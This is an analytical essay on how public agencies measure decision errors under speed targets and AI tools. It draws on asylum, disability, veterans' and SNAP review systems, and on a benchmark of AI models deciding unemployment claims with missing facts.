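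The judges' union sued in 2013, claiming that some judges were clearing cases faster by awarding benefits they might otherwise have refused (BenefitsPRO, *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas*, 2013). Errors in that direction would fit the patent evidence, because a claimant who wins everything has no reason to appeal and the judge has less to defend in writing. But the union wanted a lighter workload, and it gave no measured error rate. The appeals court ruled against it in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015), in an opinion by Posner, the judge who had warned about lists of slow colleagues.

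When one of these judges retires, the remaining judges issue about 5% more decisions for six months, according to Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*. They evidently can work faster for a while, but a count of decisions doesn't show how the extra speed affects accuracy.

In 2010, Social Security began to supplement its quota with new training, decision-support tools and direct feedback for judges, to make their decisions better and more consistent (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2024). New disability awards began to fall that same year. The fall could mean fewer wrongful grants or more wrongful denials, so it does not show that decisions improved, but it does suggest that judges' decisions can change while their production target stays the same.

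In October 2018, the US Justice Department set a quota for its immigration judges. It expected each judge to complete 700 cases a year and have fewer than 15% of their decisions sent back by the appeals board and higher courts. It suspended the quota in October 2021. The 15% limit was a poor measure of quality because it covered only appealed cases, and the results could arrive years later. It also depended on how closely the appeals board checked decisions. In a drive like the one in 2002, every judge's record would have improved without any change in the judges' work. Congress is stricter on tax and forbids the Internal Revenue Service to set any enforcement quotas for staff.

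### The British asylum backlog drive

Between June 2022 and November 2023, the Home Office cut its "legacy" backlog of older asylum claims, which the prime minister had promised to clear, by 82%. Another 97,787 cases were still waiting for a decision at the end of 2023. That total had fallen 40%, to about 58,500, by October 2025, and in November the department met its internal goal of fewer than 50,000, two months late. Tuckett credits the department with "undoubted progress" but concludes that decision quality, staff morale and retention suffered.

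To reduce the backlog, the Home Office hired more than 800 decision-makers between January and September 2023 without testing them for the skills the job needs, such as weighing evidence. It also introduced a standard two-hour interview that year. In July 2025 it raised individual output targets but took no similar step for quality, even though none of its main units was meeting the quality target. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey that summer, 84% thought senior managers put quantity first and 2% thought they put quality first. Only about a quarter regularly hit their own targets.

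The best sign that time pressure itself did damage comes from an internal review in autumn 2024. Reviewers found that some interviewers asked claimants to keep their answers short or failed to explore important facts, and the reason given was lack of time. Many caseworkers also felt that their output targets kept them from taking their five training days a year. Training is the kind of unmeasured work that Holmström and Milgrom would expect people to drop.

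The yearly quality checks give a more complicated picture. The target is for 75% of decisions to be satisfactory.

| Period | Decisions checked | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but outcome thought correct | Probably wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

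The last two periods share five months, so they are not independent. Even so, the rise since 2023/24 is larger than chance would normally produce in random samples of this size. Quality was far below its level in 2019 and 2020, when the department met the 75% target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. But it improved while the backlog kept shrinking and the pressure to produce continued.

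Decision quality was lowest soon after the rushed hiring rather than falling steadily as targets rose, so inexperience may explain much of the drop. New staff improve with experience, but these often left before they had learned much. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers quit, typically after about 11 months in the job. The Home Office also began a quality improvement plan in March 2025. The higher targets of July 2025 affected only the last four months in the table, and every unit got them at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The hiring and short training were part of the backlog drive, so the evidence supports blaming the drive as a whole for some of the lost quality, but it can't isolate the effect of the targets.

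Figures on repeat interviews need the same caution. The rise from 2.1% to 17.7% described in the previous section happened before the July 2025 increase, so that increase did not cause it. The two-hour format probably caused some of it, since an interviewer who runs out of time may have to arrange a second session. Such a session delays everyone but does not mean that anyone made a mistake. Other repeat interviews do reflect mistakes, and the inspectors later found that poor practice in the first interview accounted for up to 75% of the extra interviews held in February 2025 because the original was inadequate.

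The share of decisions that reviewers judged probably wrong stayed between 6% and 7% while the satisfactory share rose by nine points, so most of the improvement was in reasoning and procedure. The drive's defenders could fairly say that few outcomes were wrong even at its worst, but two other findings weaken that reassurance. Senior caseworkers who re-checked the reviewers' work rated only 38% of it satisfactory in the year to October 2025. A central team also examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum in August and September 2025 and found that 37 (79%) lacked enough evidence and were likely to be incorrect.

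The inspectors call that second exercise limited, and a grant with too little evidence behind it may still be right. But the results are hard to reconcile with a 6% error rate. If those 47 cases were typical, routine checks were missing many wrongful grants. Inspectors also found that the Home Office had used a streamlined process to decide 11 of the 102 adult cases they examined, often with no minute to explain the reasons, which makes it harder for a reviewer to find faults in the reasoning.

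### Why agencies set targets anyway

Without some pressure to finish cases, a queue can grow indefinitely. If an office receives 1,000 claims a month and decides 900, it will have 2,400 people waiting after two years and 6,000 after five. A new claimant would then wait almost seven months before anyone opened the file, even if the decision that followed was careful. Delay also costs the state money. The Home Office pays to house many asylum seekers while they wait, some of them in hotels, which is why it has prioritised their claims since July 2024.

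Speed targets can reduce such waits. Michael Astrue, who ran Social Security when it set the 500-to-700 range, told reporters that the new standards helped bring down the average hearing time from its peak of 542 days. By 2013 it was 373 days (Legal News, 2013). Astrue had an interest in the policy's success, and other changes may have contributed, but waiting 169 fewer days matters to someone too ill to work.

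Some officials also have time to spare. Engel and Weinshall cite an earlier study of Israeli courts, by Michael Beenstock and Yoel Haitovsky, which found that judges with heavier caseloads finished more cases. Later researchers have disputed its method, but officials may still be able to speed up when they have more work. In an office where staff can work faster with almost no extra errors, a target can clear a backlog. A few very slow adjudicators can also cause long waits for the people assigned to them.

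Suppose a quota shortens the wait for a disability benefit by 169 days, or about 5.6 months, for each of 100 people who qualify. Together they spend 556 fewer months without the benefit. But if hurried judges wrongly refuse some of them, and each person refused goes without the benefit for ten years, five extra wrongful denials would add more months without the benefit than the quota removes. If the people refused could reapply and succeed within 20 months, it would take 28 extra denials.

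This calculation favors speed in one respect, because people who eventually win usually receive back pay, while people wrongly refused may never get anything. It also leaves out wrongful grants and the harm that waiting does to people who run out of savings or die before a decision. Still, a modest loss of accuracy can be worth accepting when the queue is long enough. To judge whether it has reached that point, an agency needs to know how many more wrongful denials its target is causing, and neither the Social Security range nor the Home Office's 2025 increase came with an estimate of that number.

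## Deciding what counts as a wrong decision

To count the wrongful denials that a target or an AI tool causes, an agency has to check each decision against a reference standard, and the result can depend on which standard it uses. Suppose the care assistant who quit never returned the agency's questionnaire, and the adjudicator denied the claim because nothing on file showed a good reason for leaving. A colleague who reviews the file will probably agree with the denial. An investigator who phones a former co-worker and hears how short-staffed the home was may call it wrongful.

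### What to check a decision against

The easiest standard to apply is a second review of the file. An experienced colleague reads what the caseworker read and looks for a missed document, a misapplied rule or faulty reasoning. But that colleague can't see facts that nobody gathered. *Regular procedure* (Lenegan, 2026) describes an audit in which UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, observed or reviewed 60 Home Office asylum interviews. After 19 of them the full basis of the claim was still unclear, yet in many cases officials decided without another interview. A reviewer may notice that the interviewer left a question unresolved, but can't know what the answer would have been.

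Full reinvestigation can fill that gap. An investigator contacts both sides again, obtains the records and decides the claim afresh, as the US Labor Department's accuracy programme requires for a sample of unemployment claims. This takes far longer than reading a file, so samples are small and margins of error are wide. By the time investigators start, an employer may have closed and people may have forgotten details. Sometimes investigators find a document that no caseworker could have obtained in time, which shows that the outcome was wrong, but not that the caseworker was careless. In asylum cases, the events at issue happened abroad, and contacting witnesses there could put someone in danger.

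Appeal outcomes come from an independent judge and cost the agency nothing extra to produce, but they are hard to turn into an error rate. Britain's immigration tribunal closed 26,067 asylum appeals in 2025. Judges decided 14,117 of them, and claimants won 39.5% of those. Another 31% of the closed appeals were withdrawn, mostly because the Home Office had dropped its refusal. Judges ruled against the Home Office in about 21% of all closed appeals. Adding every withdrawal raises the figure to about 52%, which overstates the error rate because some claimants withdrew and the Home Office can refuse a claim again after reconsidering it.

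Neither percentage applies to asylum decisions in general, because appeals leave out wrongful grants and people who gave up. The tribunal can also consider evidence that the caseworker never had, so a claimant may win against a refusal that was reasonable at the time. Lenegan notes that most appellants can't find a legal aid lawyer, so some people who qualify probably lose their appeals.

Later events provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the file, but the decision itself can affect them. If an agency finds someone fit for work and that person is in hospital with the same illness a month later, the finding was probably wrong. But a person the agency wrongly refuses may take a job they are too ill to do because they need to pay the rent, and their payslips will then make the refusal look correct. Asylum decisions are about risk, and a person can be in real danger and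 escape harm by luck, so their later safety doesn't show that a refusal was right.

Agreement with the AI is the easiest measure to collect, since software can compare each decision with the tool's recommendation, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a tool recommends the wrong outcome in 15 of every 100 cases. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation agrees with it 100% of the time and gets 15 cases wrong. A colleague who corrects five of the bad recommendations and accepts the rest agrees 95% of the time and gets 10 wrong, so rewarding agreement would encourage over-reliance on the tool.

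Agencies can limit the cost by combining standards. Suppose reviewers check 600 files and find 8% of the decisions wrong. Investigators then reinvestigate a random 100 of the decisions that passed and find six wrong. The estimated error rate is 8% plus 6% of the remaining 92%, or about 13.5%. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, also recommends combining methods such as peer review, random sampling and targeted review.

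### The Home Office's five-point scale

The Home Office relies mainly on file review. Its reviewers grade each error by severity. A minor error would not affect the outcome. A significant error reflects a serious weakness or omission in how the caseworker considered the claim. A fail error is bad enough that the outcome "cannot necessarily be relied upon". The errors determine the score. Tuckett gives the results for the year to October 2025.

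| Score | What the reviewer found | Share of 3,040 decisions | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% minor errors | 39% | Satisfactory | Correct |
| 2 | 20% or more minor errors | 15% | Satisfactory | Correct |
| 3 | At least one significant error | 23% | Unsatisfactory | Correct, with errors |
| 4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome is "probably correct" | 18% | Unsatisfactory | Correct, with errors |
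| 5 | At least one fail error, and either the outcome is "probably wrong" or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 6% | Unsatisfactory | Incorrect |

The scale usefully separates bad reasoning from a bad result. But a score of 5 doesn't always mean the outcome was wrong, because a safeguarding failure gets a 5 even if the person clearly qualified. The scores also don't distinguish wrongful grants from wrongful denials. Reviewers who rate a decision "probably correct" are judging the file, which may be missing a fact that would have changed their minds.

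The new labels resulted from the Home Office's review of what it publishes. Under the old labels 54% of these decisions were satisfactory, and under the new ones 94% are correct, although caseworkers did nothing differently. Norris told Parliament that the aim was "greater transparency across all decisions", and in one respect the change achieves this, because the Home Office now publishes all five scores instead of a single percentage. The blog post *A quick one from me on the stats* says that decisions scored 3 or 4 go back to the caseworker for correction. A sound refusal with a badly argued paragraph is also different from a wrongful refusal.

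Calling the 18% of decisions at score 4 "correct" goes beyond what the reviewer found, because by the Home Office's own definition each contains an error that makes the outcome unreliable. Inspectors also saw a risk that the share of poor-quality "correct" decisions would grow. "Outcome uncertain" would be a fairer label for score 4, making the figures 76% correct, 18% uncertain and 6% probably wrong.

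The blog post calls the 6% "unrealistically generous" because so many refusals are overturned on appeal. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since the 6% covers grants as well as refusals and the tribunal may have seen new evidence.

The old measure was also disputed. For the same year, the inspectors' figure was 54% and the Home Office's was 62%. With 3,040 decisions, the 95% margin is only about two points either way, so chance can't explain the eight-point gap, and it should barely matter if both sides were counting the same checks. The difference must come from the data or the definitions.

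One possible cause is the choice of cases. Inspectors left out several specialist teams, along with every entry for Liverpool or Solihull, because inaccurate records made it impossible to separate adults' cases from children's. The Home Office may have kept some of these. But if 75% of the extra decisions were satisfactory, it would have taken nearly 2,000 of them to raise the overall figure from 54% to 62%. An internal assurance team also found problems with the data in July 2025 and traced them to the move to a new version of Calibre. EIN quotes another figure from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, which found significant or fail errors in 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025. That would leave 58% satisfactory. An AI tool could change the true rate by three or four points without anyone being able to detect it in records like these.

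### Writing the form and hiding the answer

A reviewer's form should keep apart the things that a single score mixes together. Six questions cover most benefit or asylum decisions:

1. Which facts decide this claim under the rules, and is each of them on file?
2. If one is missing, did the caseworker make a reasonable attempt to get it?
3. Did the caseworker apply the right rule to the facts?
4. On this evidence, does the person qualify: yes, no or can't tell?
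5. If the outcome was wrong, was it a wrongful denial, a wrongful grant or a wrong amount?
6. Does the letter give the real reasons and explain how to appeal?

Each question needs written instructions and a few examples from closed cases. Reviewers should be able to point to the page that supports each answer. "Did the caseworker consider all the documents?" fails this test, because no page shows what the caseworker read.

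People who know the first decision tend to find reasons for it. In a blind review, the reviewer therefore uses the evidence to answer the questions about the facts and whether the person qualifies before reading the decision letter to judge its reasoning. To hide whether the caseworker used AI, someone has to remove the AI summaries, system logs and any notes that mention the tool. Reviewers must also work from the original transcript, because if they rely on the same AI summary as the caseworker, they will miss any fact it left out and won't catch the mistake.

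Even if evaluators hide which cases involved AI, reviewers may be able to tell, because letters drafted by a model can have a recognisable style. Evaluators can check this by asking reviewers at the end to guess which cases these were. If half of the cases involved AI and reviewers guess right 80% of the time, the review wasn't blind, and their opinion of the tool may have affected their scores.

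### Whether reviewers agree with each other

Before trusting a form, an agency should have two reviewers score the same decisions independently. The share of cases on which they agree is misleading when errors are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. If two reviewers each judge 200 decisions and each calls 12 of them wrong, they would be expected to agree on about 177 even if their judgments were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

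| | Reviewer B: wrong | Reviewer B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: wrong | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Reviewer A: right | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

They agree on 184 of the 200 cases, or 92%. Each calls 6% of cases wrong and 94% right, so if they were picking at random they would still agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, or 88.7% of cases. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

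kappa = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.29 is poor. The score is low because reviewer B passes eight of the 12 decisions in the table that reviewer A calls wrong. Kappa also depends on how common errors are, which makes it hard to compare between programmes, so agencies should publish the whole table. For a five-point scale, a weighted version of kappa counts a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 1 against a 2.

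Unreliable reviewers can also hide the harm an AI tool does. Suppose they catch only half of wrong decisions and mark 3% of correct ones as wrong. If the true error rate is 10% without the tool and 15% with it, they will report about 7.7% and 10.1%. The measured increase is about half the true one, and a small trial would probably find no difference.

The Home Office has a check on its reviewers, but it doesn't produce this kind of table. Senior caseworkers are supposed to examine the work of the technical specialists who do the scoring. In the year to October 2025, they rated 38% of 258 assessments of decisions satisfactory, and 45% of assessments of interviews. If the 258 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 38% would be about six points. Some units weren't doing the checks, so the sample may not represent the whole department.

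The figure for decisions had been 28% in the year to March 2025, so reviewing seems to be improving. But the published totals don't pair the two scores for each case, so they can't show whether the reviewers were too lenient or too harsh, and therefore whether the 54% is too high or too low. To find out, the Home Office would need senior caseworkers to score a random set of decisions without seeing the first score.

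### When reviewers pass what the court sends back

Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong, if they all apply a lenient standard. In 1998 the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals over US veterans' benefits, set up a programme in which staff attorneys reviewed a random sample of its judges' draft decisions. For over a decade the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91 to 95%. But when veterans went to court over decisions in which reviewers had found no error, nearly three-quarters of the cases came back to the Board, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019).

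Veterans with strong grounds are more likely to appeal, which could explain why the court returns many cases even if the Board decides most cases well. That explanation is less convincing here, because reviewers had looked at these decisions and found nothing wrong.

Because the Board chose drafts for review at random, it unintentionally set up an experiment. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compares reviewed and unreviewed decisions, using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If reviewers were catching mistakes and judges were fixing them, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court should have returned fewer of them. The study found no appreciable effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough that a large benefit is unlikely. The result doesn't show whether reviewers missed the errors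 or judges ignored the advice. But a team that reported 91 to 95% accuracy flagged at most 9% of drafts, so even if judges had corrected every one, the review could have changed fewer than one decision in ten.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board wanted a high accuracy rate, and every error that reviewers recorded lowered it. David Ames, a member of the research team who had run the review office, said its attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress.

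*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that the Board's reviewers counted only mistakes they considered "undebatable" as errors, to respect judges' discretion. Most of the team and its chief had to agree before they recorded an error. By this definition, the Board found errors in 144 of 1,779 decisions in its newer appeals process in fiscal 2022, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. But the court returned, in whole or in part, over 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed to it between 2019 and 2022. About three-quarters of its reasons concerned poor explanation, a fault that is nearly always debatable.

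Board officials replied that the law doesn't define an adequate explanation, that the court rarely reverses the Board outright, and that many cases come back by agreement in mediation without a judge examining them. These are fair points, and the 80% is not the share of veterans whom the Board wrongly refused. But court officials told GAO that such agreements generally involve an admission of error or a need for more information. And a veteran whose case comes back must wait for another decision even if the answer stays the same. GAO also found that one official calculated the accuracy rate with nobody checking the work, and GAO couldn't verify the rate for two of the four years it examined.

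### Weighing denials against grants

Once reviewers can recognise wrong decisions, an agency has to decide whether they all count equally. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and 600 of them qualify. Without AI, caseworkers wrongly refuse 60 people and wrongly approve 20, an error rate of 8%. With AI, they wrongly refuse 20 and wrongly approve 80, an error rate of 10%. The error rate rose, but the share of qualified people who were refused fell from 10% to about 3%.

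Which result is better depends on how many wrongful grants the agency would accept to avoid one wrongful denial. If that number is *w*, the weighted error totals are 60*w* + 20 without AI and 20*w* + 80 with it, and they are equal when *w* is 1.5. Anyone who thinks refusing a qualified person is more than 1.5 times as bad as paying an unqualified one should therefore prefer the tool.

The weight should vary between programmes. An agency can often pay a wrongly refused tax refund later, with interest, but it may not be able to undo a wrongful refusal of asylum if the person is sent home and tortured. Elected officials or senior managers should set the weight, because it is a choice about who is harmed by mistakes, and they should do so before seeing any results. If an agency publishes the two error rates separately, as SNAP does for denials and payments, readers can apply their own weight.

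### Deciding before the evidence is in

Some decisions can't be judged right or wrong because the file doesn't contain enough evidence. A caseworker who decides anyway has made a mistake, even if the outcome later proves correct. A Home Office team found 37 asylum grants that lacked enough evidence. A "can't tell" box on the form would have recorded the fault in those cases without guessing whether the outcome was right. Reviewers should also write down which fact is missing, so that managers can see whether caseworkers keep forgetting to ask the same question.

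AI tools may make this mistake more common, because language models tend to answer confidently whatever information they are given. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Colorado's labor department in *Learning When Not to Decide*. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment claims and deliberately left out at least one deciding fact in 56% of them. In one scenario, a worker quits after a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the job usually pays $32 to $38. Even with a cut this large, the adjudicator needs to know whether the worker objected and whether the cut applied to everyone in the same job before deciding if the worker had a good reason to quit.

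Four AI systems received the relevant law and the state's guidance for adjudicators. The table shows how often each was right, first with a simple instruction and then with detailed instructions that included one to withhold a decision when an important fact was missing.

| | Simple: all facts given | Simple: fact missing | Detailed: all facts given | Detailed: fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
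| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the simple instruction, the systems recognised a gap only 15% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the person ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. This was partly because the instruction asked the systems to "provide clear determination" in one paragraph, but a busy caseworker might well type something similar.

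The detailed instructions raised GPT 5.2's overall accuracy from 54% to 80% on the benchmark, where most cases lack a fact needed to decide them, but they also made it hold back on many cases that it could have decided. If fewer than about 22% of an agency's cases lacked such a fact, the simple instruction would produce more right answers. The agency might still prefer the detailed instructions, because an unnecessary question delays a decision by a few days, while an unfounded refusal can leave someone without their income.

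Afane and colleagues largely avoided the trade-off by splitting up the work. One AI agent lists the facts that the rules require, another looks for each of them in the case, and a supervising agent rechecks both and either lets the decision go ahead or names what is missing. This method was 89% accurate on both complete and incomplete cases. When they merged the supervisor with the second agent, accuracy on incomplete cases dropped to 70%.

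The same team designed the questions and the method, so the 89% result needs testing on cases that others have chosen. All four systems are older than today's leading models, which may do better. Real files are also messier than the benchmark, because the two sides often contradict each other rather than simply leaving out a fact. An agency could run its own version by taking closed cases, removing one deciding fact from some of them, and giving them to caseworkers with and without the tool. It would then record how often each group asks for the missing fact before deciding.

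## How benefit agencies estimate error from samples

The US food assistance programme, SNAP, has one of the most elaborate systems for checking benefit decisions. State agencies decide the claims, the federal government pays for the benefits, and both check random samples every year to estimate how much money is paid wrongly. An agency testing an AI tool could copy SNAP's combination of a large, cheap check and a small, more independent one. SNAP's history also shows the risk of tying money to error rates. In the 2010s, several states lowered theirs without making better decisions.

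### From one household to a state's error rate

Each month a state draws two random samples, one of households that received benefits and one of decisions to deny, suspend or end them. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Sampling*, a state usually picks every *k*th case on its list after a random start. If it has 600,000 households and needs 100 cases that month, it takes every 6,000th. A state with at least 60,000 households must review 2,400 paid cases a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to dispute its error rate because of the sample's size. For denials, suspensions and terminations, the largest states must review 800 cases, or 680 with the same promise. Reviewers may not swap a difficult case for an easier one, since households that are hard to reach may also be the ones whose benefits are wrong.

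A state reviewer then fully reinvestigates one month of the household's claim. eCFR's *Review of active cases* requires the reviewer to read the file, interview the household face to face, and confirm facts such as income with employers, banks or other outside sources where the household's own documents are not enough.

Suppose a family received $420 for March, but payslips show that the caseworker understated the mother's wages and the right amount was $330. The reviewer finds a $90 overpayment. The US Department of Agriculture's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) describes a second step, in which the reviewer repeats the calculation for the month when the caseworker last approved the case and records the smaller of the two errors. If the error in that earlier month was only $60, the reviewer records $60 as the state's error.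 The department proposed dropping the second calculation in 2023 but had not changed the regulations by July 2026.

SNAP's official error rate leaves out small errors. According to USDA, the tolerance was $57 a month in fiscal 2025 and is $58 in 2026, so in 2025 an overpayment of $57 didn't count and one of $60 counted in full. This avoids arguments over a few dollars but leaves out a lot of money. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), a conservative group that wants tighter controls on SNAP, cites a GAO finding that errors below the tolerance made up 38% of misspent dollars in 2013. The tolerance was $50 that year and $37 in 2014, so part of any change in the official rate may come from the tolerance rather than from caseworkers' accuracy.

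### The federal re-review and its formula

State reviewers work for the agency they are checking, so federal reviewers re-examine some of their cases, about 400 a year in a large state. eCFR's *Federal monitoring* lets federal reviewers work mainly from the state's records, though they can also phone the household or investigate in person. If the state disagrees with a federal finding, it has 20 days to request an arbitrator who took no part in the review.

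USDA now has 400 federal findings, which it trusts more, and 1,020 or 2,400 state findings, which may be lenient. It combines them with a regression estimator, set out in eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*:

y′ = y + b × (X − x)

Here is the calculation for an invented state that pays an average of $300 a month to each household.

| | Overpayments | Underpayments |
|---|---|---|
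| y: average error in the 400 cases, as federal reviewers found it | $24.00 | $5.00 |
| x: average error in the same 400 cases, as the state found it | $18.00 | $4.50 |
| X: average error in the state's full sample, as the state found it | $21.00 | $4.00 |
| b: slope | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| y′: corrected average error | $26.70 | $4.60 |
| y′ as a share of the $300 average benefit | 8.9% | 1.5% |

The state's payment error rate is the sum of the two, 10.4%. The state's own reviewers would have reported $25 of error per household, or 8.3%.

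The formula makes two corrections. State reviewers missed some overpayments, finding $18 per household in the 400 cases where federal reviewers found $24. Those cases also happened to contain smaller errors than the full sample, $18 against $21 on the state's count, so the federal average is a little low for the state as a whole. The slope determines how much of that $3 gap to add back. Statisticians get it by fitting a straight line through the 400 pairs of findings, and a slope of 0.9 means that each extra dollar the state finds goes with 90 cents more in the federal finding. The slope would be 1 if the two sides agreed on every case, and the formula would then return the state's average for the full sample, while unrelated findings would give a slope of 0 and the formula would return the federal average.

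What USDA gains is precision. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of findings, the combined estimate is about as precise as a federal review of *m* cases, where

1/m = (1 − r²)/400 + r²/1,020

With a correlation of 0.9, *m* is about 790, so 400 federal reviews give an estimate as precise as nearly twice as many would give alone. Any agency that checks case files and reinvestigates a few of the cases can use the same calculation, and an AI reviewer could do the file checks.

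The weakest part of the system is its treatment of unfinished reviews. Some households move away or refuse to cooperate. When a state completes less than 98% of its sample, USDA raises the state's overpayment rate by 2 × (1 − C) × S, where C is the share completed and S is the standard error, roughly half the 95% margin of error. USDA adjusts the underpayment rate the same way. If a state completes 95% of its reviews and the standard error is one percentage point, the adjustment adds 0.1 percentage points. If the completed cases have an error rate of 10% and the missing ones would have had 30%, the true rate is 11%, so the adjustment makes up only a tenth of the one-point shortfall.

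### What the 10.62% leaves out

USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, slightly lower than the year before. Fox 5 New York put the sum involved at $10.1 billion. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. If a state pays one household $100 too much and another $100 too little out of $2,000 in benefits, its error rate is 10%, even though it spent the right total.

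A household that the state wrongly refuses receives no payment, so the 10.62% can't include it. USDA uses the second sample for refusals, suspensions and terminations, and calls the result the case and procedural error rate. This rate counts wrong outcomes and faulty procedure together. Because it counts cases instead of dollars, it can't be added to the payment error rate or show how much food money the wrongly refused households lost. Ho and colleagues doubt that pandemic strain explains the rate's high level in 2023, because SNAP applications grew by only about 10%.

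Federal checking is also more limited here. In the largest states, federal reviewers re-examine about 160 of these cases and check whether the file contains enough to justify the state's finding.

Even the second rate misses some eligible people. The sampling rules exclude households whose benefits stopped because their approval period ran out, which can happen to a family that qualifies but never received the renewal form. When the state refuses someone for not sending a payslip, reviewers normally call the refusal valid as long as the state asked properly and allowed enough time, even though the payslip might have shown that the person qualified.

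### How states lowered their rates in the 2010s

For years USDA paid bonuses to states with the lowest or most improved error rates and fined some states with high rates. Between 2004 and 2015 the bonuses totaled over $220 million and the penalties almost $27 million. Each error that state reviewers recorded could therefore affect their own agency's bonus or fine.

The USDA Office of Inspector General examined eight states and reported in 2015 that all eight had used private consultants or internal committees to shrink errors before reporting them. The consultants mostly taught reviewers to look harder at cases where they had already found a mistake. A reviewer who discovered that a household earned more than the caseworker had recorded might collect extra payslips, hoping that averaging over a longer period would lower the income figure. Another might ask about prescription costs the household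 had never claimed, since a new deduction would offset the error. In one case, a committee member suggested averaging child support over a longer period and asking about childcare costs, and the overpayment fell from $164 to $84.

Each of these steps could pass for thoroughness. The payslips were real, and the prescriptions probably were too. The bias comes from making further checks only on cases where there is an error to remove. Suppose reviewers find 20 errors in 200 cases, and further checks clear five of them. If the same checks on the other 180 cases would have found nine new errors, the true count is 24, but the state reports 15.

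Auditors could trace the effect in a few places. In one state, the committee examined 53 error cases and reduced or removed the error in 16, which lowered the state's error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. Extra investigation by reviewers had already lowered a rate from 3.86% to 3.45%, apparently in the same state. The auditors also compared error rates before and after each state hired a consultant.

| State | Year hired | Rate before | Rate after |
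|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 2004 | 8.77% | 4.94% |
| Nebraska | 2005 | 5.60% | 4.45% |
| Florida | 2007 | 8.59% | 4.15% |
| Wisconsin | 2009 | 7.38% | 1.11% |
| Texas | 2010 | 6.90% | 2.13% |
| Maryland | 2012 | 6.06% | 3.40% |
| Vermont | 2014 | 9.66% | 2.58% (provisional) |

The average fall was 55%, or 52% after allowing for the national trend. USDA's food agency objected that the auditors had not considered other causes. The auditors replied that they had found no sign of better training or computer systems that could explain such sudden drops. A state is also most likely to hire help after an unusually bad year, and its rate would tend to fall somewhat after such a year anyway. The contracts and case notes are better evidence than the table. One consultant's website promised to "immediately and rapidly reduce your State's error rate", and a state SNAP director told auditors that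 bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

The federal re-review was a poor defence because federal reviewers relied heavily on files that the states had prepared. Suppose state reviewers in the invented state above had hidden $6 of overpayment per household so well that the files no longer showed it. Then y, x and X would each fall by $6, and so would the regression-corrected figure. The official rate would drop by two percentage points.

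USDA followed the audit with its own inspection of all 53 state agencies. It could validate the data from only 11, and it published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. More than half the agencies were still using committees improperly, and more than half were misapplying the eligibility rules during reviews, sometimes on purpose. Agri-Pulse, a farm policy news service, reports that eight states had claimed rates of 1.16% or less for 2014 and that seven of them had used the same consulting firm. Inspectors found that one of the eight, Alaska, had destroyed records. The national rate was 3.66% for 2014 and 6.3% for 2017, the next year for which USDA published one.

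The Justice Department then pursued states for false claims. Its *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* reports Wisconsin's admission that its reviewers discouraged households from cooperating so that the reviewers could drop error cases, asked leading questions, and left verifying information out of the documents they showed USDA. Florida paid $17.5 million and gave up another $14.7 million in bonuses, according to the Justice Department. The department's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million* puts settlements to date with eight states and the consultant, Julie Osnes, at more than $67 million. Tennessee settled without a finding of liability.

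Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. USDA kept the two-stage review, although an expert panel had recommended in 1987 that federal staff do all the checking, and the inspector general had urged USDA to consider this. In 2023 USDA proposed a smaller change, that reviewers not share a supervisor with the staff whose decisions they check.

### The bill for a high error rate

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 tied far more money to the error rate than the bonuses did. From October 2027, a state whose rate is at least 6% but under 8% must pay 5% of its SNAP benefit costs. The share is 10% for rates of at least 8% but under 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more. For the first year, states can choose whether their 2025 or 2026 rate applies. States with the highest rates can delay paying for up to two years. Payments Dive, a trade publication, reports that all but 10 states were above 6%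 in fiscal 2025.

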